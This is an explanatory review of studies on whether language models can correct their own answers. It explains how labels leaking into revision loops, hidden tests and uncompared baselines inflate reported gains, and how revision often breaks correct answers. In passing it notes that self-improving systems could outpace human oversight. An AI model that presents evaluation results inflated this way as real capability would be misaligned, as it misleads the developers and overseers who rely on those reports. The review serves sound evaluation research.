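# Testing Claims That Language Models Correct Themselves: Why Many Reported Gains Vanish Under Stricter Controls

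## What self-correction is and what is claimed for it

In self-correction, a language model revises its own earlier answer. Researchers have tried it on arithmetic, programming, question answering, dialogue and the removal of harmful content, and many papers since 2022 report that the second answer is better than the first. The method is appealing partly because it needs no retraining, since the model that wrote the answer also reviews it. How much of the reported improvement is real depends a good deal on how the researchers ran the comparison.

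*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey, divides the usual self-correction procedure into three stages. First, the model writes an initial response. Next, the same model or another source produces feedback on it. Finally, the model writes a revision based on the question, the initial response and the feedback.

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, give an example from school arithmetic. Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice the siblings' combined salary. The task is to find the total for all three. The model's initial response correctly put the siblings' joint income at $15,000 and the mother's at $30,000, but then gave $30,000 as the total. The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The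 model replied that the sum should include all three people. When a last prompt asked for an improved answer, the model gave the correct total, $45,000. However, the review prompt presupposes that the answer has problems. In real use, nobody knows beforehand which answers are right, so a correct initial response would get the same prompt.

Some procedures skip the written feedback and prompt the model for a better answer. Others review each step of the reasoning as the model produces it.

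In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer the first time. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. This is clearly true for some tasks. Checking a list of politicians born in New York, one name at a time, is easier than compiling the list. It is much less clear for a chain of arithmetic, because checking the chain takes roughly the same skill as writing it. Huang and colleagues argue that, given a well-designed prompt, the initial response should already be about the best the model can do with that prompt. Asking for a review then only adds more text, which may lead the model away from a good answer.

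### Where the feedback comes from

In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets no information beyond the question and its own output. External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as test results, search results or the output of a proof checker. This difference affects how a gain should be interpreted. If a compiler rejects a program and points to the faulty line, the model still has to repair the line but does not have to find it.

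It is not always clear whether feedback counts as external. Developers often have a second model call criticise the output of the first. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), using a separate call does not in itself make the critique external evidence, because without an independent observation it is another inference from much the same material. Huang and colleagues, however, count feedback from other models as external. That seems reasonable when the critic is a different model, which may have knowledge that the first one lacks, but hard to defend when the critic is another copy of the same model. Tests that a model writes for its own program are a mixed case, because the model chooses the tests but running them produces a result that was not in its output.

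Some experiments also use an oracle label, which is the known correct answer or a signal derived from it. Nobody would have this label in real use.

### Revision during use and training on a model's own outputs

Self-correction, as Kamoi and colleagues define it, happens while someone is using the model. It doesn't change the weights, the numerical parameters set by training, so the next question starts from the same model. In self-training, developers collect a model's own outputs, keep those that look good and train the model on them, so any improvement carries over to later questions. The two can be combined. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that the improved answers from its procedure could serve as training data, creating a loop of self-improvement.

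An AI system can also change lastingly without any change to its weights. An agent is a system that takes actions and responds to their results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model plus a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. In harness evolution, an AI system repeatedly edits a harness and keeps the versions that score higher. *RRSI* (2026) describes the usual loop: run the current harness on a set of tasks, summarise what happened, have a model propose new harnesses, score them on the same tasks and keep the best. Because the loop selects harnesses by their scores on those tasks, a fair test needs held-out tasks, which played no part in developing or selecting the harness.

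*Harness^2* (2026) traces this line of work to the refinement methods of 2023 and classes all of it as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take part in their own development and each improvement makes further ones possible. Safety researchers watch for this as a risk because a system that improves itself quickly could outpace human oversight. The label is now common. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which grades the evidence behind such claims, lists papers from September 2026 alone that apply it to medicine, audio and AI research.

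Self-critique has also been proposed as a safeguard. According to Kamoi and colleagues, Bai and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a model could revise its own harmful replies when prompted. If results are inflated, developers may rely on a safeguard that does not work, and forecasters may mistake a flaw in an evaluation for a sign of accelerating progress.

### Four methods from 2023

Most later work, favourable or critical, goes back to four methods published within about two months of each other in 2023. They ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and similar models, which are now several generations old, so the figures below don't reflect how current models perform.

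Kim and colleagues called their method Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). It follows the procedure in the Valerie example, and the critique and revision can repeat. Accuracy rose from 77.95% to 85.43% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and also rose on the seven other reasoning benchmarks. In these tests, the researchers stopped the loop once the model's answer matched the correct one. They also built an agent for MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. The agent scored 37 percentage points above the best earlier results from supervised learning and 27 points above the best from reinforcement learning.

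In Self-Refine (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it for up to four rounds. The model is prompted to give specific feedback that suggests a concrete change. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, though Kamoi and colleagues object that the prompts for the first draft were weak. Gains varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4, the share of dialogue responses that judges preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while the gain on mathematics was between 0 and 0.2 points, depending on the model. Madaan and colleagues traced the small gain on mathematics to the feedback stage, where ChatGPT responded that everything looked good on 94% of the problems.

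*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for agents that try a task several times. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is stored in a memory that the actor reads before its next try. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the method solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone, with the model writing its own tests. The paper also reports gains of 22 points on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, and 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. On HotPotQA, the feedback between attempts came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the method did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, at 77.1% against 80.1%. The paper also proposes, as a safety measure, that overseers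 could read the reflections to check an agent's intent before it uses a tool.

In multi-agent debate, the method of Du and colleagues, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers, and update their own. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic expressions and from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school problems. Du and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on the grade-school problems. A single model reviewing its own answer got 75.0%, slightly below its starting point, and a majority vote among the copies got 81.0%. Majority voting therefore produced half of the eight-point gain without any debate, and each of these figures had an error of about four points.

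### Sampling several answers instead of revising one

The majority vote is one of several methods that use extra computation to make independent attempts. Kamoi and colleagues do not count these methods as self-correction, because no attempt draws on an earlier one, but they are the main alternatives to it.

Self-consistency means sampling several independent answers and returning the most common one. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) argued that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistaken reasoning tends to lead to different ones. Sampling 40 answers per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers short enough that matching ones can be counted, so it suits arithmetic problems better than essays.

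Best-of-N means sampling N answers and returning the one that a judge or verifier ranks highest. It also works for long answers, but the quality of the result is limited by how well the judge ranks the answers.

The third term, pass@k, is a measurement: the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones:

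$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. If two of ten samples are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Averaging over all problems gives the benchmark score.

Pass@k is easy to confuse with Best-of-N, and the gap between them can be very large. One model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample. When they drew 100 samples per problem and returned the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 samples passed the tests, but returning a correct sample for all of those problems would require using the tests to choose it.

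Scores for repeated revision can measure either the last attempt or success on any attempt, depending on what the agent returns. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) sets out a scheme in which an agent without tests returns its last attempt, while an agent with tests returns any attempt that passes. Under the second rule, a single success anywhere in the sequence earns credit, much as it does under pass@k.

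Revision also takes more model calls than a single answer. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, one round of feedback and revision takes three calls in total, and two rounds take five. A compute-matched comparison gives both methods the same budget of tokens, calls or money per question, so the natural baseline for two rounds of revision is a vote among five samples.

### Three claims that need different experiments

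The claim that self-correction works can mean several things. Kamoi and colleagues separate three research questions that papers often treat as one, and each needs its own experiment.

| Question | What the revision may use | Initial response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its best initial response unaided? | The question and the model's own output | The best the model can produce | The initial response |
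| Can it do so with outside information? | Any information available in real use | The best possible, with the same information wherever it helps | The initial response |
| Is the final result better than other methods? | Any information available in real use | Can be weak | Strong alternatives at similar cost |

"Best" here means that the initial response should use everything available at the revision stage. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of RARR, a 2023 method that searches the web to find mistakes in an answer but writes that answer without any search. Such an experiment can show that the final answers beat those of other methods, but not that revision improves on the best first attempt, because the model could have searched before answering. A code interpreter is different, since there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

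A single paper can address more than one of these questions without making the switch explicit. Kim and colleagues compared RCI on arithmetic mainly with the model's own first answers, which bears on the first question, and on web tasks with other methods, which bears on the third. A result on one question does not answer another, because a procedure may improve on its own first draft and still lose to a majority vote, and a system that starts from a poor draft may end up ahead of every rival. An auditor should therefore first write down which of the three claims a paper makes, because that determines which comparison to look for.

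Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. They found wide agreement that reliable external feedback helps, and they considered the third question open.

Results on the first question are better with newer models, but still mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested intrinsic self-correction on 29 models with downloadable weights. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, though one model gained 27.6 points on Corr2Cause. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they expected revision to help, and found significant gains on every benchmark when they pooled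 results from five models. The most consistent gains came on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. They did not compare revision with self-consistency, so their results address the first question but not the third.

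## Count what revision repairs and what it breaks

Most papers on self-correction report accuracy before and after revision. The difference reflects the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong. An auditor needs both counts, since a procedure that helps one model can harm another simply because the second started with fewer mistakes.

### The break-even point

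Suppose a model's initial responses are right on a share p of the questions. Revision makes right a share r of the wrong ones (the repair rate) and makes wrong a share b of the right ones (the breakage rate). Repairs add (1 − p)r to accuracy and breakages take away pb, so the change is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,b$$

Revision therefore helps only if

$$\frac{r}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

None of this depends on a theory of how models behave. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the equation an exact accounting identity, and it holds for any procedure that takes in one set of answers and returns another. The required ratio climbs quickly as initial accuracy rises:

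| Initial accuracy p | Ratio r/b needed | Highest breakage rate that perfect repair could offset | Change if r = 30% and b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% | +12.5 points |
| 90% | 9 | 11.1% | −1.5 points |
| 95.5% | 21.2 | 4.7% | −3.4 points |

With the rates in the last column, revision stops paying once initial accuracy passes about 86%.

The figure of 95.5% comes from Huang and colleagues, whose GPT-4 run went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of revision. Reitich works out that, since only nine answers were wrong at first, revision could have repaired from zero to nine of them and broken from eight to 17 of the right ones.

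Zhang did publish the separate counts, which include two Llama models that each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K, broke 19.1% of its right answers but still gained 25.5 points, because its initial accuracy was 17.4%. Llama-3.1-70B, on BoolQ, broke only 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because it started at about 89%. If the smaller model had started at 90% with the same two rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy by almost 14 points.

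In practice the rates would probably change, because they depend on the procedure and the questions, and a strong model's remaining errors may be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model repaired their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of DeepSeek, the stronger model, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. If that is right, strong models have both fewer errors to repair and a lower chance of repairing each one.

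The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same initial answers on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell under all five, but it fell least under the neutral prompt. Prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer broke more correct answers than they repaired wrong ones.

Models may break correct answers during revision partly because they tend to find errors where there are none. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program, and asked whether each program met the task's requirements. The models often rejected correct programs. They made more misjudgments when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and propose a fix, as many revision prompts do.

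Some apparent repairs only change an answer's formatting. Scoring software extracts the answer from the model's text and marks it wrong if it can't be read. If the first response is unreadable and the revision puts the same answer in the expected format, the change counts as a repair. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these cases from changes of content. In its experiments with small and mid-sized models, revision appeared to help in some settings and hurt in others, but almost all of the difference came from formatting. A transition table should therefore give unreadable answers their own category.

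### Finding an error and fixing it

A repair usually takes two steps: the model flags its answer as wrong and then produces a right one. Suppose it changes only the answers it flags. If it flags a share d of its wrong answers and fixes a share f of those, the repair rate is r = df. If it also flags a share a of its right answers and changes a share h of those to wrong ones, the break rate is b = ah. A low repair rate can therefore mean that the model flags few of its errors or that it fixes few of the ones it flags, and these two problems call for different remedies.

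Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, on five tasks, including sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution, except on one task, where a program did. In one word-sorting solution, the model dropped a word at the fourth step. The annotators had no special training and agreed almost perfectly.

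Five models then had to name the step with the first mistake or answer that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

For the second stage, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which reasoning step was wrong. The model replaced that step with a different one and continued from there. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure from randomly chosen steps, since any second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck.

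| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers broken, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Giving the model the true location of the mistake raised the repair rate on every task, which supports the claim that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. "Can correct them" is generous, though, because on every task more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Tyen and colleagues also note that the benefit depends on initial accuracy. At the repair and breakage rates for shuffled objects, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, and one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The second figure is uncertain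 because the breakage rate is based on only three broken answers out of 45.

The error's location came from annotations that nobody would have in real use. By simulating imperfect locators, Tyen and colleagues estimated that on most tasks a locator would have to be right about 60 to 70% of the time before revision repaired more answers than it broke. A small classifier they trained to locate errors beat prompting on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was at most 38%.

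Newer models are much better at finding the mistakes in this dataset. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 located between 64% and 92% of the mistakes, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. The general claim that "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors" is therefore out of date. But PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, and models may find another model's mistakes more easily than their own.

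There is some evidence that models find their own errors harder to recognise than errors from elsewhere. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tests a model on its own wrong answers and on wrong answers supplied by the researchers. It measures recognition with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as the model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The score was 1.78 for the model's own errors, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from outside and 5.08 for wrong answers unrelated to the question. The paper attributes this pattern more to plausibility than to authorship. This is still a problem for self-correction, because a model is likely to find its own errors plausible.

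A model that can find an error cannot necessarily fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told which of their answers to four-choice questions were wrong. Ruling out the first choice and guessing among the other three would repair 33.3% of these answers. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3%, a Claude model 37.2%, and GPT-4o 33.4%, which is level with guessing. A Mistral and a Llama model repaired only about 17%, so they clearly lacked the ability to fix a known error. These results are compatible with those of Tyen and colleagues, who pointed to the faulty step and forced a change there, whereas these models were told only that an answer was wrong.

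*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) reports an extreme case. The system reworded each question three times and replaced the model's answer with a fresh sample if most of the rewordings led to a different answer. With a small Qwen model, agreement across the rewordings ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But replacing the answers flagged this way did not fix the errors. Every task ended with the same outcome as a single answer would have given, even though the system made more than four times as many model calls.

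### How a checker can be accurate and useless

Reports on error detection often give the share of verdicts that were correct, which means very little when most answers are right. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had models grade individual steps of mathematical solutions. In their test set, 91.6% of the steps were correct, so a checker that approved every step would be 91.6% accurate and catch no errors. GPT-5-mini caught some errors but was 79.0% accurate.

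If a model gets 955 of 1,000 answers right, a checker that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones will flag 36 of the 45 errors and about 96 right answers. Only 27% of its flags point to real errors, although nearly 90% of its verdicts are correct. Whether revision helps then depends mostly on how many of those 96 right answers it makes wrong. An auditor should ask for both the share of errors caught and the share of right answers wrongly flagged.

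Making a checker more lenient changes both how much revision repairs and how much it breaks. Murugaboopathy and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that it was grading too strictly, and by how much. False alarms fell by half and accuracy rose to 85.7%, still below that of a checker that approves everything. The feedback moved the model's threshold for calling a step unsound, but did not improve its ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones when both kinds counted equally. A better threshold is still useful, particularly for a strong model, where false alarms do a lot of harm.

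A model can find more errors when given varied prompts. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B identified the mistake in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, counting a mistake as found if the model identified it with any of 12 prompts. In real use, someone would have to decide which of the 12 verdicts to believe. The result also covers only flawed proofs, so it doesn't measure how many sound proofs the model would reject with the same prompts.

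A model that fails to spot an error when prompted may still have information about that error in its internal states. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites a 2025 experiment that applied classifiers to a model's internal states as it wrote an answer. For one model on one dataset, the classifier scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for asking the model directly.

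A model's agreement with itself is not a substitute for detecting errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten leading models produce something to a specification and then judge whether the result met it. In a medical setting, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified. This correlation across ten models does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it undercuts the idea that an answer is safer because the model that wrote it approved it on a second look.

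A system that detects errors even moderately well can revise selectively. Zhang trained gates that decide from the initial response alone whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy unchanged at 56.1%, while revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. A gate therefore has to beat both never revising and always revising. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't rule out that test data was used to tune some of the gates.

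### Where recent models gained and where they did not

The most favourable recent evidence for intrinsic self-correction comes from Stav and colleagues, who published full transition tables for four sets of questions. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro (version 3 on some benchmarks and 2.5 on others).

The large gains came on SAT, a set of easily checked logic puzzles in which the model has to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Flash Lite from 60.7% to 82.9%, Haiku from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek from 78.6% to 92.7%. Gemini Pro, the strongest model, still rose from 97% to 100% because revision made none of its correct answers wrong.

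On the other question sets, repairs and breakages came much closer to cancelling out. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Revision changed whether the answer was correct on more than a quarter of the questions, which the two accuracies alone don't show.

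Stav and colleagues report transitions as shares of all questions. Dividing these by the share of initial responses that were wrong or right gives the rates in the formula. The table includes one result from HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions.

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Breakage rate | r/b | Ratio needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 8.2 | 0.5 | +30.3 points |
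| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 0.3 | 0.2 | +6.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.1 points |

Mistral and Haiku started from almost the same accuracy, so the contrast between them comes from their repair and breakage rates alone. The DeepSeek result shows how gains on very hard benchmarks can mislead. Revision broke 63% of its right answers, but accuracy still rose by almost half because there were so few right answers to lose. That breakage rate makes it hard to believe the model could tell which of its answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro broke a far smaller share of its right answers, but starting from 84% accuracy, it gained only about one point.

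To learn which tasks benefit from revision, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score the 23 BBEH tasks on how easy an answer is to check and how much reasoning the task requires. Both scores correlated with average gains, at 0.65 and 0.54. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. The pattern was weaker for individual models, and model-assigned scores are imprecise, but it fits the SAT result. On the multiple-choice tasks, the first prompt allowed only a single letter while the revision prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning, so some of the gains there may come from the chance to reason at all.

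The clearest case of over-revision came in Codenames, a word game in which the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest that a revision rate this high can be a warning sign, since the model is replacing nearly all its clues instead of keeping the good ones. A high rate doesn't always mean a lower score, however, because Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score went up.

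The study has no sampling baseline with equal compute, so these gains bear on the first research question but not the third. Such a baseline would be especially strong for SAT, because a few lines of code can check a proposed solution. The obvious version would draw two or three fresh answers and return any that passes.

### Whether more checking can make up for poor judgement

If a model's judgments of its own answers are unreliable, a natural remedy is to average many judgments of each answer. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) drew 128 answers per problem, had the same model score each one repeatedly, and returned the answer with the highest average score. They tested selection rather than revision, but a model choosing between its first answer and a revised one faces the same problem with two candidates.

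Their measure is ranking error: among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, the share in which the wrong one scores at least as high. For a single pair, let q be the probability that the procedure ranks it the wrong way round. That probability splits into two parts:

$$q = q^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the model misranks a pair half the time, each part is 0.25. If it misranks the pair every time, the variance is zero and all of the error comes from bias.

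Averaging more scores moves q towards zero for pairs where the right answer has the higher expected score, because occasional errors average out. For pairs where the wrong answer has the higher expected score, q rises towards one, so extra checking makes the mistake more likely. Bias therefore falls at first, as q approaches zero for the first kind of pair, and then levels off.

Buvanesh and colleagues observed this with two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on mathematics, programming and puzzles. Between ten and 20 rounds of scoring, variance fell by 19 to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66 to 87% of the remaining error. Accuracy levelled off at an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128, the score a perfect judge would reach with the same answers. The gap consists of problems for which the model had written a right answer but failed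 to pick it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, also fell short of pass@8, by about nine points, when choosing among eight attempts at computer tasks.

In one example of bias, a competition problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The right answer was 1/576, but 67 of the 128 attempts gave 576 because they assumed without justification that all three numbers were greater than one. A majority vote would therefore have failed too. When GPT-OSS-20B scored one of these wrong solutions by itself, it gave full marks 19 times out of 20. The model evidently missed the unjustified assumption when checking, just as it had when solving, so another 20 checks of the same kind would not have helped.

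Scoring the same solution alongside other answers did help. When the model scored it in random groups of four, it gave the solution one or two out of ten in 17 of 20 cases. In one of those groups, seeing a competing answer led the model to question the assumption. Buvanesh and colleagues based their selection method on this kind of grouping, and the 14.3-point gap remained after the improvement.

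A stronger outside judge reduced the bias further. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's answers, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. More checking can compensate for erratic judgement, but when a model is consistently wrong about an answer, the check must add something new, such as a competing answer, a better judge or a test the answer can fail.

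## Check whether the correct answer reached the model

A check is useful only if it adds information that the model's own review lacks, and the correct answer adds the most. Benchmarks usually store the correct answers with the questions, so a single line of code can let a revision procedure use them before the final scoring. The reported gain then includes help that nobody would have in real use.

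### Four ways for labels to get in

| Where the label enters | What to look for in the paper | What to look for in the code |
|---|---|---|
| It decides when revision stops | Wording such as "until correct", or accuracy that never falls between rounds | A loop whose exit condition compares the output with the answer key |
| It serves as feedback between attempts | A "success signal" of unstated origin, or retries on failed questions only | A call to the scoring function before the last attempt |
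| It selects the attempt to submit | A single-attempt score for a method that made several attempts | The same tests choosing the program and scoring it |
| It guides the choice of prompts or settings | An "optimal" number of rounds with no separate development questions | Settings that differ between benchmarks without explanation |

RCI is the standard example of oracle stopping, using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Kim and colleagues, who allowed at most two rounds of revision, disclosed this and described the label as one more source of feedback. When they ran RCI without labels, it did only as well as the first answers on half of the benchmarks and worse on the others. The paper gives this result one sentence in the main text and puts the numbers in an appendix, while basing its claim on the tables of results with labels. Huang and colleagues complain that papers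 often put details about labels in such less prominent places.

Reflexion's HotPotQA experiments used the label as feedback between attempts. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong and stopped after three failures in a row. Shinn and colleagues write that the method corrects mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". This is true of the answer's text, which the agent never saw, but the agent still learned from the label that an attempt was wrong.

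The baseline agents could also retry failed questions, and they solved none of them on later attempts, so the written reflections probably added something to the bare signal. But the experiment can't show whether the agent would improve on questions that nobody had graded. Later descriptions of the method can obscure this limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Reflexion's evaluator as a success-or-failure signal or a score such as the number of tests passed. Whether such a signal exists in real use depends on the task, so a reader has to trace its source in each paper that adopts the design.

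Hidden tests cause a similar problem in programming. Shinn and colleagues argue that three earlier systems, AlphaCode, Self-Debugging and CodeRL, relied on the benchmark's own tests and so could not report a valid pass@1 score. If a system uses hidden tests to choose which of k attempts to submit, its score is really pass@k.

The last route is choosing settings after seeing the scores, which is harder to spot because the label never enters the running program. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) reports RCI's success rates for 12 combinations of round counts. On four clicking tasks, the combination that the paper recommends averages 93%. Choosing the best combination for each task after seeing the scores would raise the average to almost 100%. Some of that difference may be real, since tasks can need different numbers of rounds,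 but some is luck, and only testing on new tasks can show how much. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that searching for a review prompt that raises a benchmark score uses the benchmark's answers.

The surest way to rule out the first three routes is to rerun the method on a machine without the answer key or the hidden tests, save the final outputs, and score them afterwards. Ruling out tuning requires freezing every setting and then collecting new questions.

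### Why oracle stopping cannot lower accuracy

Oracle stopping protects every right answer from revision, so the breakage rate is zero. The change in accuracy is then just (1 − p)r, which cannot be negative. If each round repairs a share s of the answers that are still wrong, accuracy after k rounds is

$$1-(1-p)(1-s)^k$$

Under oracle stopping, the correct label is used to decide when to stop revising, so the model doesn't have to do the hardest part of the job, which is to leave right answers alone. Accuracy can then rise steadily even if the repairs are luck. A procedure that starts at 75% and repairs only 5% of the remaining errors per round would reach 85% after ten rounds. A rising curve under oracle stopping is therefore not evidence that the model can judge its own work.

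### The same procedure with and without labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran a paired experiment to measure how much the labels contributed. They reused the earlier papers' prompts and allowed up to two rounds of correction. In one condition, the loop stopped once an answer matched the correct label, while in the other, every answer went through both rounds.

They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge), and 100 questions from HotPotQA. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on 200 random questions from each of the first two sets and the same 100 from HotPotQA.

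| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, with labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
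| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in all six rows with labels, but without them it was lower after two rounds in every row. The largest change was for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where the first review changed at least about half of the right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this dataset often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, which is not multiple choice, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time.

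The size of that collapse isn't necessarily typical, because Huang and colleagues chose the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 after finding that the March version almost always judged its first answer to be right. The March version would presumably have lost much less accuracy without labels and gained less with them. The GPT-4 samples are also small, so its two-point gain on GSM8K amounts to four questions. The agreement across all six rows is more convincing than any single row.

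Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) found similar losses on other tasks in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* Self-correction without access to the correct answers lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3% on base-9 addition and from 45.7% to 21.8% on questions about family relations. They tested the same June 2023 version, so their results extend the finding to more tasks but not to more models.

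All of these models are long out of date, and some newer ones gain from revision without labels, as Stav and colleagues found on logic puzzles. The design is still useful because it keeps the model, prompts and questions the same and changes only the stopping rule. Any paper that uses labels in its loop could add the second condition with little extra work.

### What blind guessing would score

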